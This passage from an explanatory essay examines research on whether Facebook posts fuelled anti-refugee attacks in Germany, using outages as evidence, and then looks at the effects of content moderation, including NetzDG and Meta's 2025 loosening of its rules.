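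This pattern could have another cause. A shocking news story might produce both angry posts and attacks, and the towns with the most Facebook users might react most strongly to it for reasons unrelated to Facebook. Müller and Schwarz therefore studied internet and Facebook outages. If the posts lead to attacks by reaching people on Facebook, the extra attacks should disappear during outages. The table illustrates this reasoning with invented numbers of attacks per 100 towns.

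| Towns | Week with few posts about refugees | Week with many | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few Facebook users | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Many Facebook users | 1.2 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| Many Facebook users, during an outage | 1.2 | 1.7 | 0.5 |

In this example, attacks increase everywhere, perhaps because of the news. They increase by 0.6 more in towns with many Facebook users. This difference disappears during an outage, so Facebook is probably its cause.

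In an earlier version of the paper, Müller and Schwarz (2019) report that outages "fully undo" the correlation between social media and hate crime. The link was also weaker when other big news distracted people, and it did not appear for posts on subjects other than refugees. These findings make it less likely that towns with many Facebook users were simply more violent.

The *New York Times* reported in August 2018 that attacks were about 50% more common where Facebook use was one standard deviation above the national average. This is the best-known figure for the size of the effect. Places with more Facebook use may also differ in other ways, so the figure does not show that Facebook accounted for a third of the attacks there.

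Critics also questioned how the researchers measured Facebook use. Facebook doesn't publish the number of users in each town, so an early version of the paper relied partly on the followers of the very popular German page of Nutella, the chocolate spread. A page that appeals to almost everyone can be a reasonable guide to where Facebook users live, but this method counts only people who reveal their location, and they may differ from the rest. Outages are also short and attacks are rare, so few attacks can have happened during an outage. An internet outage also cuts people off from news sites and messaging apps, though an outage of Facebook alone mostly avoids that problem.

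Like deactivation, an outage takes away all of Facebook, so it can't isolate the effect of ranking. Facebook with a chronological feed might have produced just as many attacks. The study is still good evidence that social media can turn hostility into violence.

Germany's NetzDG law, fully in force from 2018, threatened large platforms with heavy fines if they failed to remove illegal posts quickly. Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2022), in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, found that the law reduced anti-refugee crimes in towns with more far-right Facebook users. The law did not regulate ranking, so removing posts appears to have reduced violence without any change to how the remaining posts were ranked.

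No published experiment has changed a feed's ranking and measured the effect on violence. The closest is the Indian trial with random posts, in which people saw fewer toxic posts but their political attitudes did not detectably change. Killings are so rare that even a trial with millions of users could miss an effect on them, and randomly assigning people to see more incitement would be unethical.

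### Looser rules since 2025

Facebook expanded its moderation after the violence in Myanmar, then later partly reduced it. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, allow more kinds of statement about immigration and gender, and stop searching automatically for less serious violations of its rules. It said its systems had been removing too much legitimate speech.

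The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, has since compared almost 8 million Facebook comments aimed at members of the US Congress before and after the change. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta’s lax community standards have led to increased harassment* that abuse tripled. The article's subheading gives a fourfold increase for hateful comments, but the title of the group's own post gives that figure for violent threats.

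These numbers mostly concern Facebook's moderation rules on which comments may stay up, rather than the ranking that determines how prominently comments appear. If Facebook stops removing threats, people can find them under a politician's post even if the ranking hasn't changed.

The new rules may not have caused all of the increase, however. A new president took office in the same month, and American politics became angrier for reasons that had little to do with Facebook. Meta also stopped ranking political posts lower that January. If that led more people to see and comment on politicians' posts, the number of abusive comments could have risen even if their share of all comments stayed the same. Comparing the abusive share of comments on posts with similar numbers of views would help to separate the effect of the new rules from that of the ranking change.

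A year after Facebook announced it was reducing some moderation, a local group in Myanmar monitored more than 600 hateful posts on Facebook, Telegram and TikTok. Facebook deleted half of those that broke the standards the group applied. The Rohingya were still the main target (Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar*).
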